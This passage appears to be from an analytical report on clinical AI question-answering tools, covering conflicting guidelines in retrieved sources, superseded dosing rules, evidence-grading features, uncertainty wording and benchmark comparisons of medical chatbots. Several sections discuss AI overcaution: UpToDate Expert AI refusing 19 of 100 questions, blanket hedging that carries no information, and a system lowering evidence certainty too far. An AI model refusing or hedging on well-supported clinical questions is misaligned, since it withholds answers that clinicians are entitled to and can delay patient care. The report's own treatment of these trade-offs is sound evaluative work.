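Ren found the conflicts between guidelines by accident, while auditing the models' answers to 2,989 questions. For each question, the models received up to three passages that another model had graded as highly relevant. In 16 cases, an answer seemed to contradict its sources because two of the passages gave conflicting advice, so an answer that followed one could be marked as contradicting the other. Ren checked each conflict word for word against the original documents.

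The collection could contain many more conflicts than the 16 the audit found in 2,989 questions. The audit examined only flagged answers, so it missed any conflict where the model's answer passed the detector. It also missed conflicts between passages that the models did not receive together.

Ren prints three of the conflicts in full. The last column below is worked out from the passages.

| Question | First source | Second source | Patients for whom the advice differs |
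|---|---|---|---|
| When should a woman repeat emergency contraception after vomiting? | Hesperian: within 3 hours | WHO: within 2 hours for the same kind of pill | Those who vomit 2 to 3 hours after taking it |
| When does active labour start? | WHO midwifery modules: when the cervix is 4 cm dilated | WHO Labour Care Guide: at 5 cm | Those between 4 and 5 cm |
| When does a delayed placenta need action? | WHO midwifery modules: after 1 hour | NICE: after 30 minutes with active management, 60 minutes without | Those with active management, 30 to 60 minutes after birth |

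Active management means that staff give a drug and take other steps to speed up delivery of the placenta. In all three cases, the sources agree about everyone outside the group in the last column, so a warning that named the group would be more useful than a general statement that the sources conflict. Ren leaves it to clinicians to judge whether the differences matter for patients.

### Real and apparent conflict

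A conflict is real if both pieces of advice apply to the same patient and the clinician cannot follow both. The contraception conflict is real for a woman who vomits two and a half hours after taking a combined pill, because Hesperian would have her repeat the dose and WHO would not.

The sources conflict on labour partly because they describe different charts. The midwifery modules describe a modified partograph, a chart of the progress of labour, which staff start filling in at 4 cm of cervical dilation. Staff start WHO's newer chart, the Labour Care Guide, at 5 cm. A midwife who asks when to start charting therefore needs the threshold for the chart her clinic uses. If the tool follows whichever passage comes first, it could give her the threshold for the other chart.

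In the placenta example, the sources use different terms as well as different times. WHO's modules define a "retained" placenta, while NICE defines a "prolonged third stage" of labour and then refers staff to its advice on retained placentas. Software will miss the conflict if it treats these as different outcomes. If it treats them as the same but ignores how staff managed the birth, it will report a conflict for every woman, including those for whom both sources allow an hour.

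A difference in dose can also explain an apparent conflict, as it may for the tenecteplase trials in stroke. To check this, the software needs the dose from both trials. If either dose is missing from the retrieved passage, the software should report that it cannot determine whether the conflict is real.

Some conflicts remain after all these checks. For example, two American blood pressure targets from 2017, one below 150 and the other below 130, covered many of the same patients.

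### A superseded rule: converting methadone

Two sources can also conflict because one gives an out-of-date rule. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes factors that convert a daily dose of an opioid into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), so that clinicians can estimate a patient's exposure to different opioids on one scale. In 2016 CDC's factor for a patient taking 80 mg of methadone a day was 12. The current factor, from its 2022 guideline, is 4.7:

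$$80\times 12=960\ \text{MME}\qquad\qquad 80\times 4.7=376\ \text{MME}$$

If a clinic recorded the first figure in 2020 and the second in 2026, the patient's exposure would seem to have fallen by 61%, even though the dose had not changed.

CDC's conversion factors estimate opioid exposure and are not for switching a patient from one drug to another. A doctor who replaced 80 mg of methadone with 376 mg of morphine could cause a fatal overdose. A tool that shows the figure should also show this warning.

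This conflict is easy to resolve if the tool's data show that CDC replaced the 2016 factor. The publication date of the retrieved page may not be enough, because a page written in 2025 can still repeat the old factor. The tool needs to record when each rule took effect and what replaced it.

Outdated rules can also distort tests of AI models. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audits MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patient notes. It estimates that at least 27% of the benchmark's 1,047 test answers are wrong or impossible to compute from the note. The paper names differences between guideline versions as a source of ambiguity, though many of the errors it describes have other causes, such as misread laboratory values. The benchmark accepts numerical answers within 5% of its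 own, so an answer key that used the factor of 12 would mark 376 as wrong.

To recompute the answers, Ye and colleagues had a model look up the current, generally accepted rule for each score. When they graded leading models of February 2026 against the new answers instead of the originals, measured accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points. Using the newest rule makes sense for methadone, but it can't settle a disagreement between two current guidelines.

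### When national guidelines disagree

A model tested on guidelines from several countries may lose marks for following the wrong country's advice. Tan and colleagues used guidelines from nine countries or regions and two international bodies. For each recommendation, they had DeepSeek-R1 (2025) write a conversation between a patient and a clinician, then cut it off just before the clinician gave the recommended advice. The tested model wrote the next reply, and GPT-4o judged whether it contained the recommendation. GPT-5 included it 63.2% of the time, the best result of eight models, and Llama 3 8B (2024) included it 21.8% of the time.

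This scoring allows only one right answer per conversation. If the conversation came from the guideline with a blood pressure target below 150 and the model recommended below 130, the model would score zero, although a major American guideline supports its answer. Some failures could therefore be cases where a model followed a different guideline, but the scores do not show how many.

Tan and colleagues partly allow for national differences by asking for conversations that fit the guideline's country. A model may then be able to infer which country's advice to follow. That would not help with the blood pressure targets, because both guidelines are American.

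The benchmark also gives no credit for pointing out a disagreement, so a reply that explained both targets would earn the same mark as one that gave only the expected target. A fairer benchmark could accept any answer that a current guideline for that country supports, and give extra credit for mentioning the others. Tan and colleagues have extracted much of the data this would require, including each recommendation's country, date, strength and clinical context.

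To describe a disagreement between countries, a model must also attribute each recommendation correctly. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues gave the models complete conversations and asked them to identify the recommendations and name the guidelines they came from. DeepSeek-R1 identified 89.6% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 13.2%. GPT-5 had the highest score for naming guidelines, at 29.7%. A model that answers from memory may therefore state two conflicting recommendations and still attribute them to the wrong organisations. Retrieval makes attribution easier because the software can label each passage with its source and page, as MAM-AI does.

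### Ways of showing a conflict

Once a tool has found a conflict, it has to fit it into an answer that a busy clinician will read. For the woman who vomited two and a half hours after taking combined pills, four formats might look like this:

| Format | What the midwife would read |
|---|---|
| Citations alone | Repeat the dose if she vomited within 3 hours (with a link to Hesperian). |
| A sentence noting disagreement | Repeat the dose if she vomited within 3 hours. Sources differ on the time limit. |
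| Side-by-side table | Hesperian: 3 hours. WHO: 2 hours for combined or progestin-only pills, 3 hours for ulipristal. |
| Recommendation with the dissent and its reason | She does not need another dose, according to WHO's 2-hour limit for combined pills. Hesperian's limit is 3 hours. Neither source explains the difference. |

Ren's claim that citations make disagreement visible is true only if the answer cites both sources and the midwife opens them. In the example, she would see a single recommendation with a genuine reference and have no reason to look further. Under MAM-AI's published instructions, the model must cite the documents it uses and keep most answers under 200 words, but the instructions don't cover what to do when the documents disagree.

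A sentence that only notes that sources disagree is short, but the midwife can't tell from it what to do. It would also be equally prominent whether the difference was trivial or dangerous. Elicit's opening sentence about tenecteplase was more informative because it described the disagreement.

A side-by-side table works well when the right answer depends on a detail such as the type of pill, because the clinician can find the row that fits the patient. But it can make unequal sources look equal. For example, a table with one column for each methadone factor would present a withdrawn rule as if it were still in use.

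A recommendation shown with the dissenting view gives the midwife something to act on and lets her disagree. It is also the hardest format to produce, because the tool must choose a side and explain why the sources differ. A language model can easily invent a plausible explanation, so it should give one only if the sources support it.

Someone also has to decide how the tool handles conflicting sources. Ren suggests preferring the local or most recent protocol, showing both sources, or flagging the conflict to the clinician, and considers the question unsolved. Preferring local guidance would respect the rules that a midwife in Zanzibar works under, but Ren describes the collection's Zanzibar and Tanzanian documents as mainly competency standards, curricula and service standards, so there may often be no local treatment advice to prefer. Preferring recent guidance would fix the methadone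 example but could replace a careful older guideline with a weaker new one. MAM-AI can't yet reliably fall back on declining to answer either, because none of the signals Ren tested could be used to identify when it should.

The best format probably depends on the kind of conflict. If a newer rule has replaced an older one, the tool can give the current rule and mention the old one in case it appears in the patient's records. If the advice depends on the patient or the dose, a table or a conditional answer is clearer. If current guidelines really conflict and clinicians have agreed in advance which source should take priority, it seems best to show that source's recommendation along with the dissenting one. Without that agreement, the tool should show both positions without choosing.

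Ren did not test any of these formats, and a funding delay prevented a planned study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Researchers could test the formats by showing clinicians the same conflict in each one, then asking what they would do for the woman who vomited after two and a half hours and whether they thought the sources agreed. The researchers would also need to time the answers, and to include questions on which the sources agree to check that the warnings don't make clinicians doubt settled advice.

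## Grading the evidence and wording the uncertainty

A label such as "low confidence" beside an answer has two possible meanings. The studies may be weak, or the model may be unsure that it has read them correctly. Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, want systems to report the two separately, with one rating for the certainty of the evidence on each critical outcome and another for the model's confidence in its own summary. Either can be high while the other is low:

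| Certainty of evidence | Model confidence | Clinical example | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Should a patient with extra heartbeats after a heart attack take flecainide? A large trial found more deaths on such drugs, and the tool has the full report. | Act on the answer if the patient resembles those in the trial |
| High | Low | What dose of a new anticoagulant is best? Large trials have settled it, but the tool found only an abstract that omits the dose. | Open the trial report |
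| Low | High | Do lower steroid doses save lives in vasculitis? The tool has the review, and the model correctly reports that the question is open. | Decide with the patient; more reading will not help |
| Low | Low | Is a new drug safe in the first trimester? The tool found two case reports and can't tell whether a pregnancy registry exists. | Search further or ask a specialist |

A single "low" label would not distinguish the anticoagulant question from the question about steroids for vasculitis, although only the first has an answer in the literature. Zhang and Fu argue that a system should hand over to a person when its own confidence is low, not merely when the evidence is uncertain. By that rule, the tool should answer the vasculitis question by saying that nobody knows yet, which is correct and useful.

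Trip Database, a medical search engine, has designed a similar separation for AskTrip, its answer-writing tool. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes two scores, each from 1 to 3. Evidence Strength covers the type, consistency, directness and methodological quality of the studies. Answer Quality covers whether the answer addresses the question, uses the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions.

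One user asked whether 10% salicylic acid in yellow soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. The closest article concerned a different concentration for an unrelated condition, so Evidence Strength was 1. The answer still explained that salicylic acid breaks down thickened skin and stated that no study had compared the two products, so Answer Quality was 3. Answer Quality measures how good the answer is, not the model's confidence in it. Trip was still testing the scores in April 2026 and gave no figures for their accuracy.

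### How EvidenceGrade works

On 10 July 2026, OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, its own feature that shows clinicians a letter grade for the evidence on their question. The software first checks whether the question depends on a claim that studies can support, and TechTarget reports that it filters out simple definitions and tasks such as summarising. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, explained that a model then weighs the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results across sources, and how directly they apply to the question.

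| Grade | Evidence behind it, by the company's description |
|---|---|
| A | The best designs achievable for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples, moderate imprecision or observational data on a treatment question |
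| C | Weaker designs, such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations of several kinds |
| D | Case reports, preclinical research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

Published accounts differ on what the letter grade applies to. TechTarget reports that each cited paper receives its own grade, while Fierce Healthcare describes a process that ends in one grade for the answer. The difference matters when good studies conflict.

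### Two good trials and an uncertain answer

Suppose two well-run trials test the same drug, each with 2,000 patients on the drug and 2,000 on placebo. In one trial, 160 patients die on the drug and 220 on placebo, which is 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 on the drug (95% confidence interval 48 fewer to 12 fewer). The other trial has the opposite result, with 30 more deaths per 1,000 on the drug (95% confidence interval 12 more to 48 more). Both trials are large, randomised and precise, so both could earn an A if each paper is graded separately.

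A random-effects meta-analysis puts the average effect at zero, with a standard error of 30 deaths per 1,000, half the distance between the two results:

$$0 \pm 1.96\times 30 \approx 59 \text{ fewer to } 59 \text{ more deaths per } 1{,}000$$

GRADE reviewers would start this evidence at high certainty and lower the rating because the trials point in opposite directions for no known reason. They could lower it again for imprecision, since the pooled interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. But the disagreement also widened the interval, so careful reviewers would try not to penalise it twice. They would probably settle on low or very low certainty, which a clinician could not tell from two As beside the references.

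A single letter grade for the whole answer could reflect the conflict, because Nadler includes consistency among the factors the model weighs. But the published definitions do not make clear which grade this answer would get. The examples for a B do not include conflicting results, and strong designs get a C only if they have serious limitations of several kinds.

GRADE reviewers also rate each outcome separately. COURAGE, the trial of stents for stable angina, provides stronger evidence about deaths than about chest pain because patients knew whether they had received a stent, so a single letter grade can't describe the evidence for both outcomes.

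An A also doesn't mean the same thing as "high certainty". The grade depends on the best study designs achievable, so a well-run pregnancy registry could get an A on a question about a drug's harms. Under the traditional GRADE method, evidence from the same registry would start at low certainty. Guidelines with strong recommendations also qualify for an A, although panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, for instance when patients are likely to die without treatment.

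iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post from a competitor, adds several limitations that it attributes to OpenEvidence's own account. An automated search may miss relevant studies, and negative ones can be harder to retrieve. The software may mistake several papers about the same patients for independent confirmation. It may also count a meta-analysis and then count the trials inside it again. One answer can combine claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety, each of which GRADE reviewers would appraise separately.

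### Who has checked the grades

No one appears to have independently validated EvidenceGrade. The public information about its method comes from the company, directly or through the press. OpenEvidence (2026) described the feature as a starting point that clinicians' feedback would improve, but did not report how often its grades match those of human reviewers. The eleven evaluations in *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* predate the feature.

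It also matters who evaluates these tools. After general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence in the *Nature Medicine* comparison of June 2026, physicians in a preprint study scored OpenEvidence highest on every measure. The health news site STAT reported, according to TechTarget, that OpenEvidence had supplied the data, paid the respondents and helped plan the data collection without disclosing its involvement.

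Even accurate grades would not detect errors in the answers. Ten days after the launch, OpenEvidence argued that the strength of the underlying evidence determines how trustworthy a medical answer is. The wrong heart-drug dose that pharmacists in Wisconsin found in one of its answers is a counterexample. Even if excellent trials supported the correct dose, a grade based on those trials would not show that the answer gave a different one. Trip's Answer Quality score is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

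### How closely models match human ratings

To grade evidence automatically, software has to make judgments that reviewers normally make. Agreement figures for language models mostly concern risk of bias, which is only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of trials when chance would produce 60%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

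*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four models with a human reference standard. On RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging bias in trials, kappa ranged from 0.06 for ChatGPT o3 (2025) to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0 (2025). All four confidence intervals included zero, so none of the models was clearly better than chance. On RoB 1, the older version of the tool, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, and AC2, which is less sensitive to most trials falling in one category, ranged from 0.51 to 0.55.

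Human reviewers also disagree with each other, which makes a low kappa hard to interpret. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ratings from ChatGPT o3, a new human panel and the original systematic reviews. The median kappa was 0.33 between the model and the panel, 0.28 between the panel and the original reviews, and only 0.14 between the model and the original reviews. The model therefore agreed with the panel about as well as the original reviews did, and none of the three sets of ratings was a stable standard for judging the others.

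*When probiotics guidelines differ* notes that full GRADE ratings also vary between groups, and an automated tool could add disagreement at each step. If the tool matched reviewers 90% of the time on each of the five reasons for lowering a rating, and its errors were independent, it would match them on all five 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. The final ratings would match more often, since some errors cancel out or make no difference.

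Zhang and Fu's commentary discusses Quicker, a system that runs mostly on GPT-4o (2024) and attempts the whole process, from searching for studies to applying GRADE and drafting a recommendation, in 20 to 40 minutes. Citing the developers' evaluation, they report that Quicker's risk-of-bias ratings agreed poorly with those of guideline panels and that its extraction of numerical data was only about 72% precise. It also sometimes lowered the certainty of evidence too far. In one case, it classed a small randomised trial as observational, a mistake that under traditional GRADE is enough to lower the starting certainty from high to low.

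Guyatt wrote in *GRADE Meets AI* (January 2026) that no AI tool for these tasks, including rating certainty, was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. EvidenceGrade came out six months later, but OpenEvidence has not published agreement figures that would address his criticism.

### Verbal hedges and numbers

A correct rating still has to be put into words. For the vasculitis review, the standard GRADE wording at low certainty would be that a reduced steroid dose "may reduce" deaths. This is accurate but omits the possibility that the lower dose increases deaths, which the review's confidence interval would show. A statement such as "I am 80% confident" conveys neither possibility, and the reader can't tell whether the 80% refers to the effect of the steroid dose or to the model's reading of the review.

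GRADE's wording also depends on someone having rated the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of systematic reviews, used phrases such as "probably reduces" only where the original review had rated the certainty of the evidence. Elsewhere it reported only whether a difference was statistically significant. A clinical AI tool could follow the same rule, so that "probably" would reflect a rating rather than the model's writing style. It would also need to give confidence intervals, because significance alone can mislead.

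Words for how often something happens cause a different problem. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, wrote simulated patient questions about ten terms and put them to four chatbots in March 2025. When they required a single number, the chatbots gave these readings of five of the terms:

| Term | People's average | European Commission guidance for side effects | Average of four chatbots | Range across chatbots |
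|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Possible | 43.3% | None | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | None | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |

European guidance defines a "common" side effect as one that occurs in 1% to 10% of patients. Gemini 2.0's estimate for the word was 65.5%. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' interpretations were closer to those of lay people than to the official definitions. For "common", this was true of Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o, but the estimates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.5%) and Grok 2.0 (24.5%) were closer to the official upper limit of 10% than to the lay average.

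Anxious wording or a more severe condition in the question also significantly changed the number given for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. When the researchers did not insist on a number, ChatGPT-4o declined to give one 93.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%. Current models may behave differently, and clinicians and patients ask different questions. The safest course is for a tool to copy the frequency from the source and never convert a word into a number.

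The chatbots agreed much more closely on "likely", putting it at around 70%, and people give it nearly the same value. But GRADE's levels have no fixed probabilities, so this agreement doesn't show that 70% is the right reading of its phrase "likely has an important benefit".

### Stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in writing, as in "90% confident". Zhang and Fu warn that these statements are often poorly calibrated, though they give no figure for medical answers. Han and colleagues found that models stayed confident when given a misleading web page, but they measured confidence as the probability the models assigned to the next word. A percentage written in the answer may behave differently, so the calibration errors they report can't be applied to it directly.

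A developer can test a tool's stated confidence by collecting the answers it marked as 90% certain and checking whether about 90% were right. On an open question, an answer should count as right if it correctly describes the state of the evidence. For example, a model should get credit for answering, with 95% confidence, that nobody knows whether lower steroid doses save lives in vasculitis.

Zhang and Fu suggest other ways to estimate model confidence, such as running the same task several times, comparing different models or checking results against the judgments of guideline panels. Repetition is the easiest, but a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Panel judgments are a better check for a tool that grades evidence, although panels also disagree with one another.

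### What HealthBench measures

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has seven themes, one of which is how models respond under uncertainty. It contains 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply and assigned points to each criterion, with negative points for undesirable content. Another language model decides which criteria the reply meets. The reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

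For the uncertainty theme, physicians sorted conversations by whether more information could reduce the doubt, the doubt would remain regardless, or there was no real doubt. A reply can therefore lose marks for hedging on a settled question or for sounding too certain about an open one.

Suppose the criteria for the vasculitis question award 7 points for explaining that a lower steroid dose could increase or reduce deaths, 5 for asking how severe the disease is and 3 for being brief, and deduct 8 for claiming that the lower dose is proven to save lives. A brief reply scores 10 out of 15 (67%) if it explains the uncertainty but doesn't ask about severity, and 8 (53%) if it asks about severity but never mentions the uncertainty. An average over thousands of such scores can therefore obscure a model's failure to convey uncertainty.

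The *Nature Medicine* comparison, in which the general-purpose models outscored both medical products, took its 500 items on agreement with expert clinicians from HealthBench. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes OpenEvidence's objection that the benchmark largely rewards arbitrary points of style. The company's example was an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Such criteria measure little of clinical quality, but the objection applies less to a criterion such as "states that the trials disagree".

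OpenEvidence has since promoted its own result on a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* gives the company's figure of 82.7% for its Darwin model, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7. Darwin is a research preview, and most clinicians who use OpenEvidence get a different model. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* includes the company's caveat that such benchmarks test a model without a clinician to interpret the answer. All these are overall scores, so they do not show how well any of the systems conveys uncertainty.

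### Saying why an answer is uncertain

A clinician can't tell what to do next from a percentage or a letter grade. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes that a system explain why it is unsure and what, if anything, would reduce the doubt. The paper distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from natural variation between patients.

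In one example, a 65-year-old patient with diabetes and kidney disease arrives at hospital confused. The system flags possible high blood sugar, but recent glucose readings and a blood test are missing, so it pauses its recommendation and requests them. The blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are getting worse. The usual insulin dose now conflicts with the hospital's kidney protocol, so the system flags the conflict and proposes an adjusted dose. It still can't predict exactly how the patient will respond, and it reports that more tests would not help because the data are now complete. Because the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is high, it leaves the final dose to the clinician and suggests a follow-up to see how the readings change.

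The same amount of uncertainty can therefore lead to different responses. Zikos and colleagues' rule is that the system should defer to a person when

$$U_{\text{total}}\times R_{\text{clinical}}>\tau_{\text{safety}}$$

where $U_{\text{total}}$ is the system's total uncertainty, $R_{\text{clinical}}$ is the risk attached to the decision and $\tau_{\text{safety}}$ is a threshold that the hospital sets. With invented values, suppose the uncertainty is 0.2 and the threshold 0.5. A minor decision with a risk of 1 gives 0.2, and the system proceeds. Major surgery with a risk of 5 gives 1.0, and the system defers.

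The framework fits missing patient details better than conflicts in the literature, since a blood test may not help if two trials disagree. A tool could still give the reason for the doubt and what might resolve it, such as a dose from the clinician, the full text of a paper, or a new trial. OpenEvidence's Sackett model does part of this. TechTarget reports that Sackett takes about 30 seconds to respond, searches for longer than the company's fastest model, and is more likely to ask for clarification.

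One of the framework's rules could make contested evidence harder to see. When its recommendation differs from an active hospital protocol, the system alerts a supervisor if the estimated risk is above a threshold and otherwise suppresses the recommendation. If a new trial contradicted the protocol but the system rated the risk as low, the clinician would not learn of the trial from the system. It would be safer to follow the protocol by default and still display the disagreement.

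Nobody has tested CURE-AI with clinicians, and its only case is hypothetical. Zikos and colleagues say they would have to revise it if clinicians using such a system did not order fewer inappropriate tests or breach fewer protocols than those using standard AI.

### When every answer has a hedge

If a developer worried about overconfidence adds "the evidence is limited" to every answer, the warning carries no information. Suppose 300 of a tool's 1,000 answers rest on weak evidence. If the tool hedges all 1,000, a hedged answer has a 30% chance of resting on weak evidence, which the clinician could have assumed before reading it.

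Now suppose the tool hedges 240 of the 300 answers that rest on weak evidence and 70 of the 700 that rest on strong evidence. Then 77% of hedged answers (240 of 310) rest on weak evidence, compared with 9% of unhedged answers (60 of 690). The tool still leaves 60 weakly supported answers unhedged, but its hedges now help the clinician decide which answers to check.

Most of the evidence on language models points to overconfidence. Polzak and colleagues found it across 24 models, so more hedging would often be an improvement. But Quicker tends to lower certainty too far, and excess caution can also harm patients by delaying care that good evidence supports. Zhang and Fu therefore want developers to count both recommendations issued on weak evidence and sound recommendations withheld, and to set the balance between these errors by their clinical consequences. For a drug that prevents strokes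 but causes serious bleeding, an unwarranted hedge could harm a patient as much as an unwarranted endorsement.

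## Restricting which sources and questions a tool covers

A company can also reduce the number of poorly supported answers by limiting in advance which sources its tool may use and which questions it may answer. These scope restrictions take four main forms, which affect contested evidence differently:

| Restriction | Example | Effect when the evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| A closed collection that experts edit | UpToDate Expert AI answers from UpToDate's own topic pages | The clinician gets the editors' judgement and may not learn of a view they left out |
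| A licensed set of journals and guidelines | OpenEvidence has deals with Cochrane, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and others | The tool is more likely to have both sides, but also has more weak studies |
| A list of permitted question types | OpenEvidence declined to write a poem about medicine | None, unless the list leaves out a clinical topic |
| No advice on an individual patient | A hypothetical tool explains two blood pressure targets but will not choose one for a particular patient | The clinician sees the options and has to apply them alone |

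### Edited and open collections

Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, tests whether its AI stays within the material its editors have approved. The company's *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026) describes three checks: whether an answer is faithful to trusted clinical content, whether it is grounded in the approved sources, and how the system handles ambiguous questions or attempts to provoke unsafe replies. The company gives no pass rates.

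The grounding check should catch invented claims, but it could also penalise true ones. Suppose a trial published last week contradicts one of UpToDate's topic pages. An answer that mentioned the trial would fail the check, because the trial is not yet in the approved collection. The delay gives an editor time to read the trial's methods and perhaps find a serious flaw, but until the editor acts, the clinician doesn't learn from the tool that the trial exists.

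Editors can also hide a disagreement that is years old. If an editor preferred the lower of the two American blood pressure targets from 2017 and wrote a topic page that gave only that target, a tool limited to that page could not mention the higher one. A careful editor would describe both, so the risk depends on the quality of the page.

Restricting a tool to a fixed set of documents does not ensure that the documents agree. MAM-AI, the tool for midwives in Zanzibar, searches only 87 guideline documents, yet Ren found real conflicts among them because nobody had reconciled them first.

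OpenEvidence searches a much wider collection, which can include a new dissenting trial before any editor has written about it. The collection also contains small and badly designed studies, so the clinician depends more on the tool's ranking and summary. Doximity, a competitor, asks specialists to check a subset of its model's answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and potential bias, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026).

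### When most of the sources come from one country

A wide collection of sources can still be narrow geographically. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman asked OpenEvidence about ten common clinical cases in June and July 2025. They began each prompt with their hospital and country. Each clinician rated only answers within their own specialty, for a total of 80 ratings.

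The clinicians rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references came from the United States, and none came from the Global South. An answer about acute coronary syndrome in Canada did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines. Answers about a child's fever in Kenya did not mention malaria as a possible cause.

An answer can be accurate and still mislead. A list of causes of childhood fever written for Texas may contain only real possibilities, yet it can leave out malaria, one of the first illnesses a doctor in much of Kenya would test for. Using sources from only one country also hides disagreements between national guidelines, because the clinician sees only that country's position.

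The librarians' review of OpenEvidence suggested that naming a country helps, but Benjamin and colleagues named the country every time and still got mostly American sources. They recommend that a tool acknowledge when it cannot adapt an answer to the user's region.

The researchers' ratings are weaker evidence than their findings about references. Each researcher rated the answers for their own country, so a low score could reflect a stricter rater. Only three worked in the United States, and four of the other eight worked in Taiwan. The researchers also report that searches in the United States returned detailed treatment plans, while searches elsewhere returned very basic ones. They did not repeat any search within a country, so variation between runs could explain some of that difference.

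A twelfth clinician, in India, could not take part because OpenEvidence did not accept an Indian registration number. Restrictions on who may use a tool can therefore exclude the clinicians best placed to notice gaps in its collection.

### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

General-purpose models outperformed medical products with curated collections on all three tests in the *Nature Medicine* study of 12 June 2026. This is evidence against the idea that curation improves answers. Two tests used the public benchmarks MedQA, which has exam-style questions, and HealthBench. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care.

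The general-purpose models had web search switched on. For the 100 real questions, the researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary shown with Google search results. Three of the 12 physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

The average ratings below come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study. The last column is a recalculation that gives each refusal the lowest score.

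| System | Average rating of its answers | Refusals out of 100 | Average if each refusal scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 2 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1 | 3.49 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 | 3.13 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1 | 3.22 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 | 2.76 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two medical products, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. The averages are therefore more reliable than the rating of any one answer.

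The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented content. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. The researchers also sorted 101 optional notes that physicians wrote about low-scoring answers. The notes on OpenEvidence mostly described omissions and poor presentation, with 15 cases of incomplete content, 13 of disorganised writing and 12 of missing safety information. They described only four factual errors, compared with three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

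The researchers did not record whether the missing content included dissenting studies, and they did not assess the quality of the citations.

### How refusals change the score

The researchers left refusals out of the ratings. To see the effect, take a tool that averages 3.0 on 81 answers and refuses the other 19 questions. If each refusal scores 1, its average becomes

$$\frac{81\times 3.0+19\times 1}{100}=2.62$$

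Counting refusals also changes the order of the real systems. Google's AI Overview scores slightly higher than OpenEvidence on the answers it gave, but lower once refusals count. UpToDate Expert AI trails OpenEvidence by 0.07 before the adjustment and by 0.46 after it.

Neither method is entirely fair. A 1 on the study's safety scale means an answer is dangerous or misses critical warning signs, and declining to answer may be safer than that. But leaving refusals out favors a tool that declines the hardest questions. It would be more informative to report UpToDate Expert AI's coverage, 81%, beside its average rating, and to compare all six systems on the 81 questions it answered.

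Refusal rates are a poor proxy for uncertainty and appropriate deferral, though the researchers offered them as one when a reviewer asked how the study assessed these. UpToDate Expert AI may have refused because no topic page covered the question, even if good evidence existed elsewhere. The questions also came from users of a general chatbot, who may have asked for things that a reference work does not provide. To separate scope refusals from abstentions, the researchers would need to read the 19 refusals and check what UpToDate's pages and the wider literature contained.

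### Objections to the study

The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), released on 1 December 2025, covered only the two public benchmarks and used older general-purpose models. One of the journal's two reviewers objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model had come first. Both reviewers also worried about data contamination.

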